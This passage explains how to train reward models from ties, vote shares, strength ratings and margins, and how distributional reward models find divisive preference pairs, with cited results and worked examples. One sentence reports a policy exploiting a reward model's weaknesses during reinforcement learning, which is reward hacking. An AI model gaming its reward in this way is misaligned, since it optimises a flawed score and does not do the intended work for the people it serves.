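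Slocum and colleagues acknowledge limits to their own method, which increases variety. Raters conflict on about 37% of the judgements in HH-RLHF, probably in large part through random error. Slocum and colleagues suggest that favouring the majority reduces this noise, much as a majority vote would. In their maths tests, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. More variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, where a single success was enough. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

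Some of the narrowing that researchers measure is the removal of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from narrowing among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. The latter made up less than 10% of the lost diversity on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Nobody can make this separation for opinions, because no program can mark them as correct.

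Even for a divisive pair, answering in proportion to the votes isn't obviously fair. Suppose 60% of users want the long egg answer, 40% want the short one, and the policy can't tell which users want which. Always giving the long answer satisfies 60% of users, while giving it 60% of the time satisfies 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The cooks at the stove now get the short answer 40% of the time, but the beginners lose more in total than the cooks gain. Preference matching does worse in the three-candidate example, because it sometimes gives a short answer to people who would all have preferred the medium one. At β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ordinary penalty would give the medium answer about 96% of the time, and none of the five annotators ranked that answer last.

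Variety is more clearly useful when one person wants several story ideas, or when millions of people ask the same political question and would otherwise all get the same view. Developers could use a small β for medical facts and a larger one for stories, but someone would have to sort the prompts first. Sorting by score gap wouldn't work, because the gap doesn't distinguish mistakes from firm disagreement.

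## Recording ties and vote shares

When someone finds two answers equally good but has to pick one, the record shows a preference they don't have. A tie option, a vote share or a strength rating records more information than a single winner, but each needs its own change to the training loss.

### Two formulas with three outcomes

A reward model that learns from ties needs a formula that includes a tie as a third outcome. Statisticians worked out two such formulas decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

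Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive very small differences. An annotator names a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than a threshold, α, and otherwise calls a tie. This gives

P(long wins) = σ(gap − α)

P(short wins) = σ(−gap − α)

and a tie takes whatever probability is left. Researchers usually give the tie parameter as ν = e^α. At ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry formula returns.

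Davidson's version, from 1970, is the extension that Firth and colleagues describe. It gives each outcome a weight and divides by the total:

- long wins: e^(gap ÷ 2)
- tie: ν
- short wins: e^(−gap ÷ 2)

With ν = 1 and equal scores, all three weights are 1, so one comparison in three ends in a tie. If the long answer scores 2 higher, the weights are 2.72 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0.37 for a loss. They total 4.09, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues write the tie weight as 2ν, so their ν = 1 is ν = 2 here. A Rao-Kupper parameter of 2 also gives equal responses a one-in-three chance of a tie, which makes the two formulas easy to compare.

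| Score gap | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss | Rao-Kupper, ν = 2: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.79 / 0.15 / 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 |

As the score gap grows, the predicted share of ties falls faster under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson. The formulas also predict different ratios of wins to losses. A gap of 2 gives 7.4 wins per loss under Davidson, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, but 12.4 under Rao-Kupper. A developer who switches to Rao-Kupper therefore can't compare the new score gaps directly with the old ones.

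In training, a tie label pulls the score gap towards zero. The push on the gap from one tie under Davidson's formula is half the difference between the two win probabilities:

push = (P(short wins) − P(long wins)) ÷ 2

At a gap of 2 this is −0.29, and under Rao-Kupper it is −0.72. Both are zero at a gap of zero. A hard label on the same pair would push the gap away from zero with a strength of 0.5, in whichever direction the annotator happened to choose.

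### What forced choices do to the score gap

Most preference datasets have no tie option. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects the scores, assuming that people follow the Rao-Kupper formula and toss a coin when they would have called a tie. The long answer's vote share is then its win probability plus half of the tie probability. The coin tosses move the share towards 50%, so a Bradley-Terry model that fits the votes perfectly will learn too small a score gap.

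| True score gap | Learned gap, ν = 2 | Learned gap, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.08 |

With ν = 5, responses with equal rewards would tie two-thirds of the time, and small reward gaps would shrink by nearly half. No gap shrinks by more than ln((1 + ν²) ÷ 2ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 2 and 0.96 for ν = 5.

To correct for the coin tosses, the loss should compare the votes with the share that the model's gap would produce after the tosses. With ν = 5 and a vote share of 78.5%, ordinary training gives a gap of 1.30, and the corrected loss gives a gap of 2. Liu and colleagues make this correction by computing the bias at every training step and adjusting the gap before it enters the loss. As written, however, their algorithm enlarges that gap instead of shrinking it, which would leave the reward model with a gap of about 0.78. They liken the method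 to training with a margin, which does widen the learned gap, so the error may be only in the write-up.

The correction also requires the developer to guess ν. Almost any value can fit a set of forced votes, because a larger ν implies larger true gaps. For the egg question, ν = 5 would turn a gap of 0.405 into one of 0.71. That is right if most of the five annotators hardly cared and clicked at random, but wrong for the two cooks at the stove, who did not vote at random.

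#### How the correction performed

In a simulation with known true scores, the average error in score gap was 0.02 to 0.04 smaller for a reward model trained on ties than for one trained on forced choices. The advantage was largest when ties were most common.

Liu and colleagues then applied the correction to DPO on HH-RLHF, which has no ties. With the very small Pythia-160M, accuracy on the test pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 55.8%, 60.4% and 59.6% with ν at 2, 5 and 10. The uncorrected accuracy was barely better than chance, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a stronger model. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected model's responses won 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B, excluding ties.

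Liu and colleagues had no real tie labels for their last experiment, so they asked the same two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama answered yes for 847 (0.5%) and Qwen for 3,553 (about 2%). They then built training sets with different proportions of these ties. Tie-aware DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the proportion of ties rose, and did best when every pair was a tie. The all-tie comparison is a weak test, because ordinary DPO was then learning only from pairs without a meaningful winner. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

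### Ties in direct preference optimisation

DPO developers have usually discarded ties. Chen and colleagues quote the Llama 3 developers, who removed pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 developers, who sampled several responses and kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Extending DPO to ties takes one substitution. The score gap becomes β times the difference between the two responses' log ratios, as in ordinary DPO, and it goes into a three-outcome formula instead of the Bradley-Terry one. Under Rao-Kupper, the loss is

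loss on a win = −log σ(gap − α)

loss on a tie = −log P(tie)

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also derived this loss in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). Their version differs from Chen and colleagues' Rao-Kupper variant only in the value of α. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, so that equal responses tie about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues set it to 1.1, which raises that to half.

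#### Translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues used scores to identify ties, without people labelling any pair as tied. For their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie.

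Ordinary DPO did worse when the tied pairs were added to its training data, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. The two tie-aware variants, trained with the ties included, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. The theory predicts this smaller drift, because the best policy for an evenly matched pair keeps the odds the starting model gave the two responses.

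The clearest benefit was in the score gaps. Chen and colleagues used each trained model with the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new translation pairs as wins or ties. The pairs were split evenly between the two.

| Training, β = 0.1 | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
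| Rao-Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

A model trained without ties often scored one response in a tied pair far above the other. Its gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a gap of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to 1. After Rao-Kupper training, the standard deviation was 1.3. Discarding ties therefore leaves the gaps on such pairs arbitrary rather than close to zero.

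#### TODO

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. They labelled a pair as a tie when both responses had the same overall score. In one such pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5 and contained the same facts in nearly the same words. The standard version of the dataset still lists one as the winner.

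Two responses can get the same overall score even if one is more helpful and the other more honest, because the score is a weighted sum of ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well the answer expresses confidence. People who weigh helpfulness and honesty differently would then disagree about a pair that the training data records as a tie.

Guo and colleagues also ran a test with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots and may declare a tie. Of the experiments by Chen, Liu, Guo and their colleagues, only this one used ties that came from people. The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B on held-out pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model.

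| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| SimPO | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

With GPT-4's ties, TODO lost accuracy, though less than DPO did. With human ties, it gained 1.7 points and had the highest accuracy. One run on one model can't establish that ties from people carry information that equal machine scores lack. The UltraFeedback test set had 1,500 pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of about one point.

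Some of TODO's advantage over DPO is unrelated to ties. When the training data contained no ties, the Mistral model averaged 71.0% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning after TODO and 66.2% after DPO. With 30% ties, the averages were 67.4% and 65.6%. Without ties, the TODO loss is the DPO loss with a constant α subtracted from the gap, so this subtraction must account for the 4.8-point difference.

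### Vote shares and graded labels

A tie option lets an annotator record no preference, while a soft label combines several annotators' choices. For the egg vote, the soft label keeps the reward gap from growing past 0.405. It is less clear than this arithmetic suggests whether soft labels make a better reward model.

Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on RewardBench, where most pairs have one response that is better by design, and on PPE-P, which consists of votes by Chatbot Arena users. The figures are for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

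| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, hard | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, hard | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

The results were more consistent on PPE-P, where soft labels had the better Brier score with both MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The MultiPref rows could be explained by hard labels helping where there is a right answer, because they remove mistakes, and soft labels helping to predict how people vote. That explanation doesn't fit the HelpSteer3 rows, where soft labels did better on both tests.

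Fang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model's responses, and measured quality with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b. Hard and soft labels did about equally well when they picked the best of several samples. When they trained the policy by reinforcement learning, quality fell quickly with the hard-label model, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This difference makes sense because the size of the score gap affects reinforcement learning but not the choice of the best sample. If larger gaps fully explain the result, a developer could get the same protection with hard labels by raising β.

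#### Ordinal feedback

Soft labels normally require several annotators per pair. With ordinal feedback, one person can provide a similar label by choosing from an ordered scale. A developer might record "much better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75 and "about the same" as 0.5, then train with the soft-label loss. Fang and colleagues cite *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) among the work that supports training on labels that record more than which response won.

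Each number on the scale sets a target for the gap, so a label of 0.75 trains the reward model towards a gap of 1.10. That target is correct if a response that one annotator calls slightly better would win about three in four votes from other people. Developers can check this only by collecting several votes on some of the pairs. The same label can mean either that one person mildly preferred the response or that three of four people firmly chose it. Because both are stored as 0.75, the reward model can't distinguish strength of preference from extent of agreement.

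#### Margins

A margin keeps the hard label but makes the loss demand a larger gap on some pairs than on others. Meta's Llama 2 developers used one to reflect how much better an annotator thought a response was. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used it to reflect how far annotators agree:

margin = |votes for one response − n ÷ 2| ÷ (n ÷ 2)

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − margin)

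where n is the number of votes. A unanimous pair has a margin of 1, an even split has a margin of 0, and the three-to-two egg vote has a margin of 0.2.

The margin loss gives agreed pairs extra weight but doesn't hold back contested ones. At a gap of zero, it pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an evenly split pair, the same as an ordinary hard label. A soft label on the evenly split pair would push with a strength of zero. As in ordinary training on a majority label, no finite gap minimizes the loss for a single pair. Any restraint on contested pairs has to come from their smaller influence on the parameters that all pairs share.

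Padmakumar and colleagues lacked multiple human votes per pair, so they sampled ten judgements of each pair from Llama 3 70B. They used this margin to train a small reward model on four public datasets. For the test, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. The table gives the correlation between the average of their estimates and the models' predictions.

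| Test pairs | Number | Ordinary model | Model with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers possible | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Responses are paraphrases of each other | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| PRISM pairs | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 |
| WebGPT pairs | 25 | 0.677 | 0.637 |

The improvement on prompts with several correct answers is where it would be expected, but it is small. With 106 pairs, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.69. Both models made predictions for the same pairs, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than that. The researchers downloaded the ordinary model ready-made, but they trained the model with the margin themselves and tuned its learning rate. They report no model trained in the same way without the margin, so retraining alone could have produced part of the gain.

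Ten samples from one language model are also a doubtful substitute for ten people. They reflect the model's uncertainty, which may be low even when people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using language models this way is mixed, and they call collecting several human judgements per pair the gold standard.

### Testing reward models on equally good answers

A reward model should give nearly equal scores to two equally correct answers, regardless of how it was trained. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a set of 102 prompts called Ties, one of the benchmark's six parts. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

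The score combines two requirements. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers red, green and violet 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and the wrong answer brown 0.1. The lowest right answer is 1.1 above the wrong one, and the right answers span 0.8, so the model meets both requirements. If violet scored 0.5, it would still beat brown, but only by 0.4, while the right answers would span 1.5. Training a policy on those scores would reward a change from violet to red more than a change from brown to violet.

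| Model | Kind | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Language model as judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B model | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model as judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

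A reward model can score well overall and still have strong, arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. The Skywork V2 model had the highest average score in this 2025 comparison but scored nine points below the leader on Ties.

Reward models can get good results without tie labels. Malik and colleagues trained theirs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the scores depended heavily on the training data. Models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one collection of preferences, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. These are the best of several training runs, so chance may have widened the differences, but it is unlikely to explain all of a 25-point gain.

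The test compares the gaps between scores with one another, so multiplying all of a model's scores by ten wouldn't change its result. The test therefore can't detect overconfidence. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 82.6, but when Zhang and colleagues ran it on MultiPref, it predicted roughly a three-to-one vote on pairs that most annotators had called equal.

The Ties test also does not cover divided opinion. Malik and colleagues wanted questions with objective answers and deliberately avoided prescribing subjective preferences. Nobody objects to "green" as a colour of the rainbow, whereas a cook at the stove does object to the long egg answer. A reward model can therefore score perfectly on Ties while taking one side on every divisive pair.

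### Different votes that produce the same scores

Tie labels and vote shares preserve more information than recording only the winner, but training turns them into scores that still don't distinguish indifference from division. Suppose ten people compare the responses in each of four pairs and may declare a tie. The soft label counts a tie as half a vote for each response, and the last two columns come from Davidson's formula with ν = 1.

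| Votes: long / tie / short | Soft label | Best-fitting gap | Predicted: long / tie / short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 5 / 0 / 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 2 / 8 / 0 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 44% / 32% / 24% |
| 6 / 0 / 4 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 44% / 32% / 24% |

In the first pair everyone is indifferent, and in the second the group is split evenly. Both get a gap of zero and the same predicted tie rate. The last two pairs also get identical predictions, although nobody chose the short answer in one and four people chose it in the other. With a fixed ν, Davidson's best gap for a pair depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses, which is two for both pairs.

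Fitting ν to the data doesn't help if all pairs share the same value. If a dataset contained equal numbers of the first two pairs, half of all votes would be ties. The best-fitting ν would be 2, and the model would predict 50% ties for both kinds of pair, although the true rates are 100% and 0%.

The raw votes distinguish these pairs, so a model could learn the difference. A reward model could predict a separate ν for each pair as a second output, and a small reward gap with a low predicted tie rate would suggest that people disagree. Chen, Liu, Guo and their colleagues all fixed one value for the whole dataset. MultiPref, which includes ties and individual votes, would be a suitable dataset for testing a separate ν. Another way to separate the two cases is to predict how much the reward for a response varies.

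Even a well-predicted tie rate would need careful interpretation. A low tie rate doesn't prove that the votes reflect firm preferences, because people who skim also pick a side. A tie can also hide a conflict within one person, as when an annotator sees the case for both answers to a political question and presses "tie" to avoid choosing.

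## Predicting a distribution of rewards for each response

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response, with their probabilities. If everybody finds the two egg answers equally good, the model can give them the same average reward and narrow ranges. If half of the people love the long answer and the other half dislike it just as much, the averages can stay equal while the ranges widen. A point-estimate reward model would give the two answers the same score in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also say that using a reward model to identify divisive pairs costs less than hiring several annotators for every pair.

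### Disagreement and ignorance

A wide range of predicted rewards can mean that people value a response differently, or that the model had too little training data to estimate what they think of it. More data reduces the model's uncertainty about people's opinions but not their disagreement.

An ensemble of reward models measures uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. A developer trains several reward models, each from a different random start or on a different part of the data, and checks how far apart their scores for a response are. If the data contain thousands of votes on questions like the egg question, Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote should all give a score gap near 0.405. Their agreement would show only that they had learned the vote share well, not that the voters agreed. On an unusual prompt, the models' scores may differ widely even for an answer that every reader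 would like.

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model, which Lou and colleagues published in 2024, predicts a mean and a variance for the reward. Differences among the predictions of several such models indicate how much uncertainty more training could reduce. Fang and colleagues therefore list it both among the models that predict a variance and among the ensembles.

A predicted variance is not a pure measure of disagreement, however, since careless votes widen it too.

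### What each kind of prediction can represent

The simplest distributional reward model outputs two numbers for each response, the mean and the variance of a bell curve (a normal distribution). In this picture, an annotator's reward for each response is a random draw from that response's curve, and the annotator prefers the response with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

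P(long preferred to short) = Φ((mean of long − mean of short) ÷ √(variance of long + variance of short))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function. The square root is the total spread. When the gap between the means is a quarter of the total spread, Φ(0.25) gives the long answer 60% of the vote.

A single bell curve can't show that raters split into two groups. Suppose the three beginners rate the long egg answer 5 out of 5 and the two cooks at the stove rate it 1. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.96. A bell curve with those values peaks at 3.4 and puts 39% of its probability between 2.4 and 4.4, where there are no ratings. The variance is correct, so a developer could still use it to flag the answer as divisive, but someone who looked at the curve would conclude that many people found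 the answer middling.

Other forms can represent the two camps.

| Form | Output for each response | Accurate output for the long egg answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Centre and width of a bell curve | Mean 3.4, standard deviation 1.96 |
| Categorical | A probability for each possible rating | 40% for a rating of 1, 60% for a rating of 5 |
| Quantile | The rewards at fixed points in the ranking, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
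| Diffusion | A set of random samples | About 40% of samples near 1, 60% near 5 |

The categorical form needs a fixed list of categories and usually needs ratings of single responses, which most preference datasets lack. Its categories also limit how finely it can describe a reward.

Dorka's 2024 quantile reward model predicts a fixed grid of quantiles. Quantile regression learns each one with an asymmetric penalty. For the 30% quantile, each point by which the prediction falls below a rating adds 0.3 to the penalty, and each point by which it exceeds a rating adds 0.7. Raising the prediction from 1 towards 5 reduces the penalty by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 per point on the beginners' ratings and increases it by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 per point on the cooks', so the prediction stays at 1. For the 50% quantile, the reduction is 0.30 and the increase is 0.20, so the prediction moves to 5. The jump between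 neighbouring quantiles shows that the ratings fall into two groups. Wang and colleagues point out that the predictions can cross, so that the 70% quantile comes out below the 50% one, which is impossible in a real distribution. They also note that the extreme quantiles are unstable.

Their own model, published in September 2026, adapts diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, they mix a known amount of random noise into a rating. A small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and a frozen language model's summary of the prompt and response. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of its predicted noise in each of ten steps, ending at one possible reward. Repeating this from 32 random starting points gives 32 possible rewards, and the shape of their distribution isn't fixed in advance.

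Wang and colleagues argue that earlier distributional models can't represent several peaks. This is true of models that predict a bell curve, but a five-category model can represent two peaks by putting 40% of the probability on one end of the scale and 60% on the other.

Even a perfect reward distribution for each response isn't enough to tell whether a pair is divisive, because that depends on how the two rewards vary together across people. Suppose half of the annotators are strict and rate both egg answers 2, while the other half are generous and rate both 5. Each answer then has a wide, two-peaked distribution, yet nobody prefers one to the other.

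### Why comparisons alone do not fix the spread

As with the noise scale that Khorasani and colleagues gave each prompt, votes determine only a ratio, in this case the mean gap divided by the total spread. A mean gap of 0.25 with a total spread of 1 therefore predicts the same 60–40 vote as a mean gap of 1 with a total spread of 4. Nobody sees much difference between the two answers in the first case, while in the second many people strongly prefer the long answer and many others strongly prefer the short one.

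Fang and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted votes unchanged. With ordinary preference data, the multiplier can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A model could multiply the means and standard deviations for the egg question by four, leave all other prompts alone and still predict the same votes. This is a problem for anyone looking for divisive pairs, because they have to compare standard deviations between prompts. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike limits how much the multipliers differ.

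More responses per prompt would help. Each pair of responses gives one vote share, so three responses give three. But three responses have four unknowns among their means and standard deviations, even after fixing a zero point and a unit for the prompt. Four is the smallest number of responses that gives as many vote shares (six) as unknowns.

In practice, the ambiguity means that the predicted spread adds little information beyond the predicted mean. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on vote shares from HelpSteer2, its predicted standard deviations were strongly correlated with its predicted means.

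#### Explained variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the mean-and-variance approach as a way to detect hidden context. They summarise a whole dataset with the explained variance, the part of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the mean rewards ÷ (variance of the mean rewards + average variance around each mean)

r² equals 1 if each response has one reward that everybody agrees on, and it falls as factors outside the model's input matter more. If the responses in their simulation are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true r² is 0.34, even though people disagree only about the top fifth of them. A multiplier that applies to every response cancels out of the ratio, so the ambiguity that Fang and colleagues describe does not affect r². Multipliers that differ between prompts would still distort it.

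Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the measure to the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The explained variance was 0.89 and 0.77 for the single objectives and 0.53 for the combined data. The drop correctly indicates a hidden factor in the combined data. But careless voting would also lower the figure, and the two single objectives already differ by 0.12, so a developer with only one dataset couldn't easily tell whether 0.77 is low. Also, the hidden factor in this test was a difference in instructions rather than in taste among people doing the same task.

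### Training on ties and strength ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained their mean-and-variance model on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. They assume the label depends on the annotator's reward for the first response minus their reward for the second. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 produces a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 produces a slight preference for the first response, and a difference of 1.5 or more produces a significant preference for it. The same cut-offs, with negative signs, apply to preferences for the second response.

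These fixed cut-offs give the reward scale a unit, which largely removes the ambiguity for a pair of responses. The table shows how they apply to the two descriptions of a 60–40 vote.

| Label | Mean gap 0.25, total spread 1 | Mean gap 1, total spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long significantly better | 11% | 45% |
| Long slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| Short slightly better | 19% | 9% |
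| Short significantly better | 4% | 27% |

The two columns would give identical votes if annotators had to pick a winner. When annotators can also mark ties and rate the strength of their preference, the columns differ greatly, and the share of people who firmly prefer the short answer rises from 4% in one to 27% in the other.

The training loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of annotators' labels and the predicted probabilities. If two of four annotators found the long answer significantly better, one called it a tie and one found the short answer significantly better, training pulls the three predictions towards 50%, 25% and 25%.

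For each vote, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss is −log Φ of the ratio in the formula above. The loss doesn't use ties or strength ratings, so it doesn't set a unit for the rewards.

#### Correlated judgements

Zhang and colleagues also allow the rewards for the two responses to be correlated, since an annotator will judge two similar responses similarly. The variance of the difference becomes

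variance of A + variance of B − 2ρ × standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B

where ρ is the fraction of annotators who called a tie, times a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned on separate data. Consider two nearly identical refusals of a political request. Half of the readers may object to both, so each refusal has a wide spread, yet almost everyone calls the pair a tie. With independent rewards, the model could predict those ties only by giving each refusal a small variance. If each standard deviation is 2 and ρ is 0.9, the total spread falls from 2.83 to 0.89, and the model can predict many ties without denying that refusals divide people.

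This correlation can't be negative, but it should be on the pairs that matter most, because the people who like the long egg answer dislike the short one. If the beginners rate the answers 5 and 1 and the cooks rate them 1 and 5, the true standard deviation of the difference is 3.92. Independent rewards with the right individual variances would give a standard deviation of only 2.77, so the model has to exaggerate those variances to fit the labels.

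For ratings, the same team trained a categorical model that predicts the shares of annotators who would rate a response 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Divisiveness is measured by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. For the long egg answer this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The product would be zero if everyone rated the answer 3, but also if one group rated it 2 and the other 4, so the measure misses milder splits.

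### How well the models find divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could pick out strongly diverging pairs, those with significant preferences on both sides. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random divisive pair as more suspicious than a random pair from the other class. For the mean-and-variance models, the detector computes

size of the mean gap − λ × (standard deviation of A + standard deviation of B)

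and treats low values as suspicious. The researchers chose λ on 500 other pairs. Point-estimate models have no spread to offer, so for them the detector treats a small score gap as suspicious. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual annotators' choices that each model predicted.

| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
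| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 64.8% | 0.489 | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, ties and strength | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Five-class ratings | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The model trained on ties and strength ratings matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and identified divisive pairs better than chance. The five-class model identified them best, but its accuracy was about two points lower. A reward model can therefore predict a distribution of rewards without getting worse at predicting which response people prefer.

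An AUROC of about 0.6 is still weak. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, of which 110 are strongly divisive, as in MultiPref. If the detector's values for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means that about 20 of the 100 most suspicious pairs are divisive, compared with 11 in a random 100. To catch 88 of the 110, the developer would have to flag about 680 pairs, most of them not divisive. The detector can therefore help decide which pairs to send to more annotators first, but it is far too weak to decide automatically how to treat a single pair.

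A developer who wants only the most extreme cases can get better results by averaging over several responses. Zhang and colleagues chose the 50 WildBench prompts described earlier this way, averaging the five-class model's divisiveness scores over five chatbots' answers to each prompt. Besides the 21 disputes over refusal, they found 8 unclear requests. They had no random sample of prompts for comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

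#### Doubts about the comparison

The MultiPref test set has only about 55 strongly diverging pairs, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The AUROC of 0.615 is probably above chance, but its advantage over 0.549 is less certain.

The point-estimate models may also deserve more credit. An AUROC of 0.458 means that strongly diverging pairs tended to have slightly larger score gaps than other pairs, so treating a large gap as the sign of divergence would raise the AUROC to 0.542. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much bigger point-estimate model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so the same reversal gives 0.600, almost as good as the best distributional model. On HelpSteer2, the reversal barely helps, giving about 0.52, and the distributional models do seem to capture information there that a score gap lacks.

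The earlier loss is also probably better than it looks here. Its accuracy of 53.3% is close to guessing, but Fang and colleagues trained mean-and-variance models on vote shares, using nearly the same loss, and found them about as accurate as Bradley-Terry models. Some of the gap between 0.549 and 0.615 may therefore be due to a bad training run rather than the value of ties and strength ratings.

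### Fixing the scale with two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues solve the ambiguity with information about single responses. They imagine asking of each response whether it clears a low quality threshold and whether it clears a high one. They call these thresholds anchors. Under the bell curve,

P(response clears the threshold) = Φ((mean − threshold) ÷ standard deviation)

Two thresholds give two equations, enough to solve for the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people say an answer clears the low one while 31% say it clears the high one. The answer's mean is then 1 standard deviation above the low threshold and 0.5 below the high one. The thresholds are 2 apart, so the standard deviation is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, and the mean is −1 + 1.33 = 0.33. If the shares for another answer are 60% and 40%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 3.95.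 The second answer has the larger standard deviation, as a divisive answer should, because more people find it unacceptable (40% compared with 16%) and more find it excellent (40% compared with 31%).

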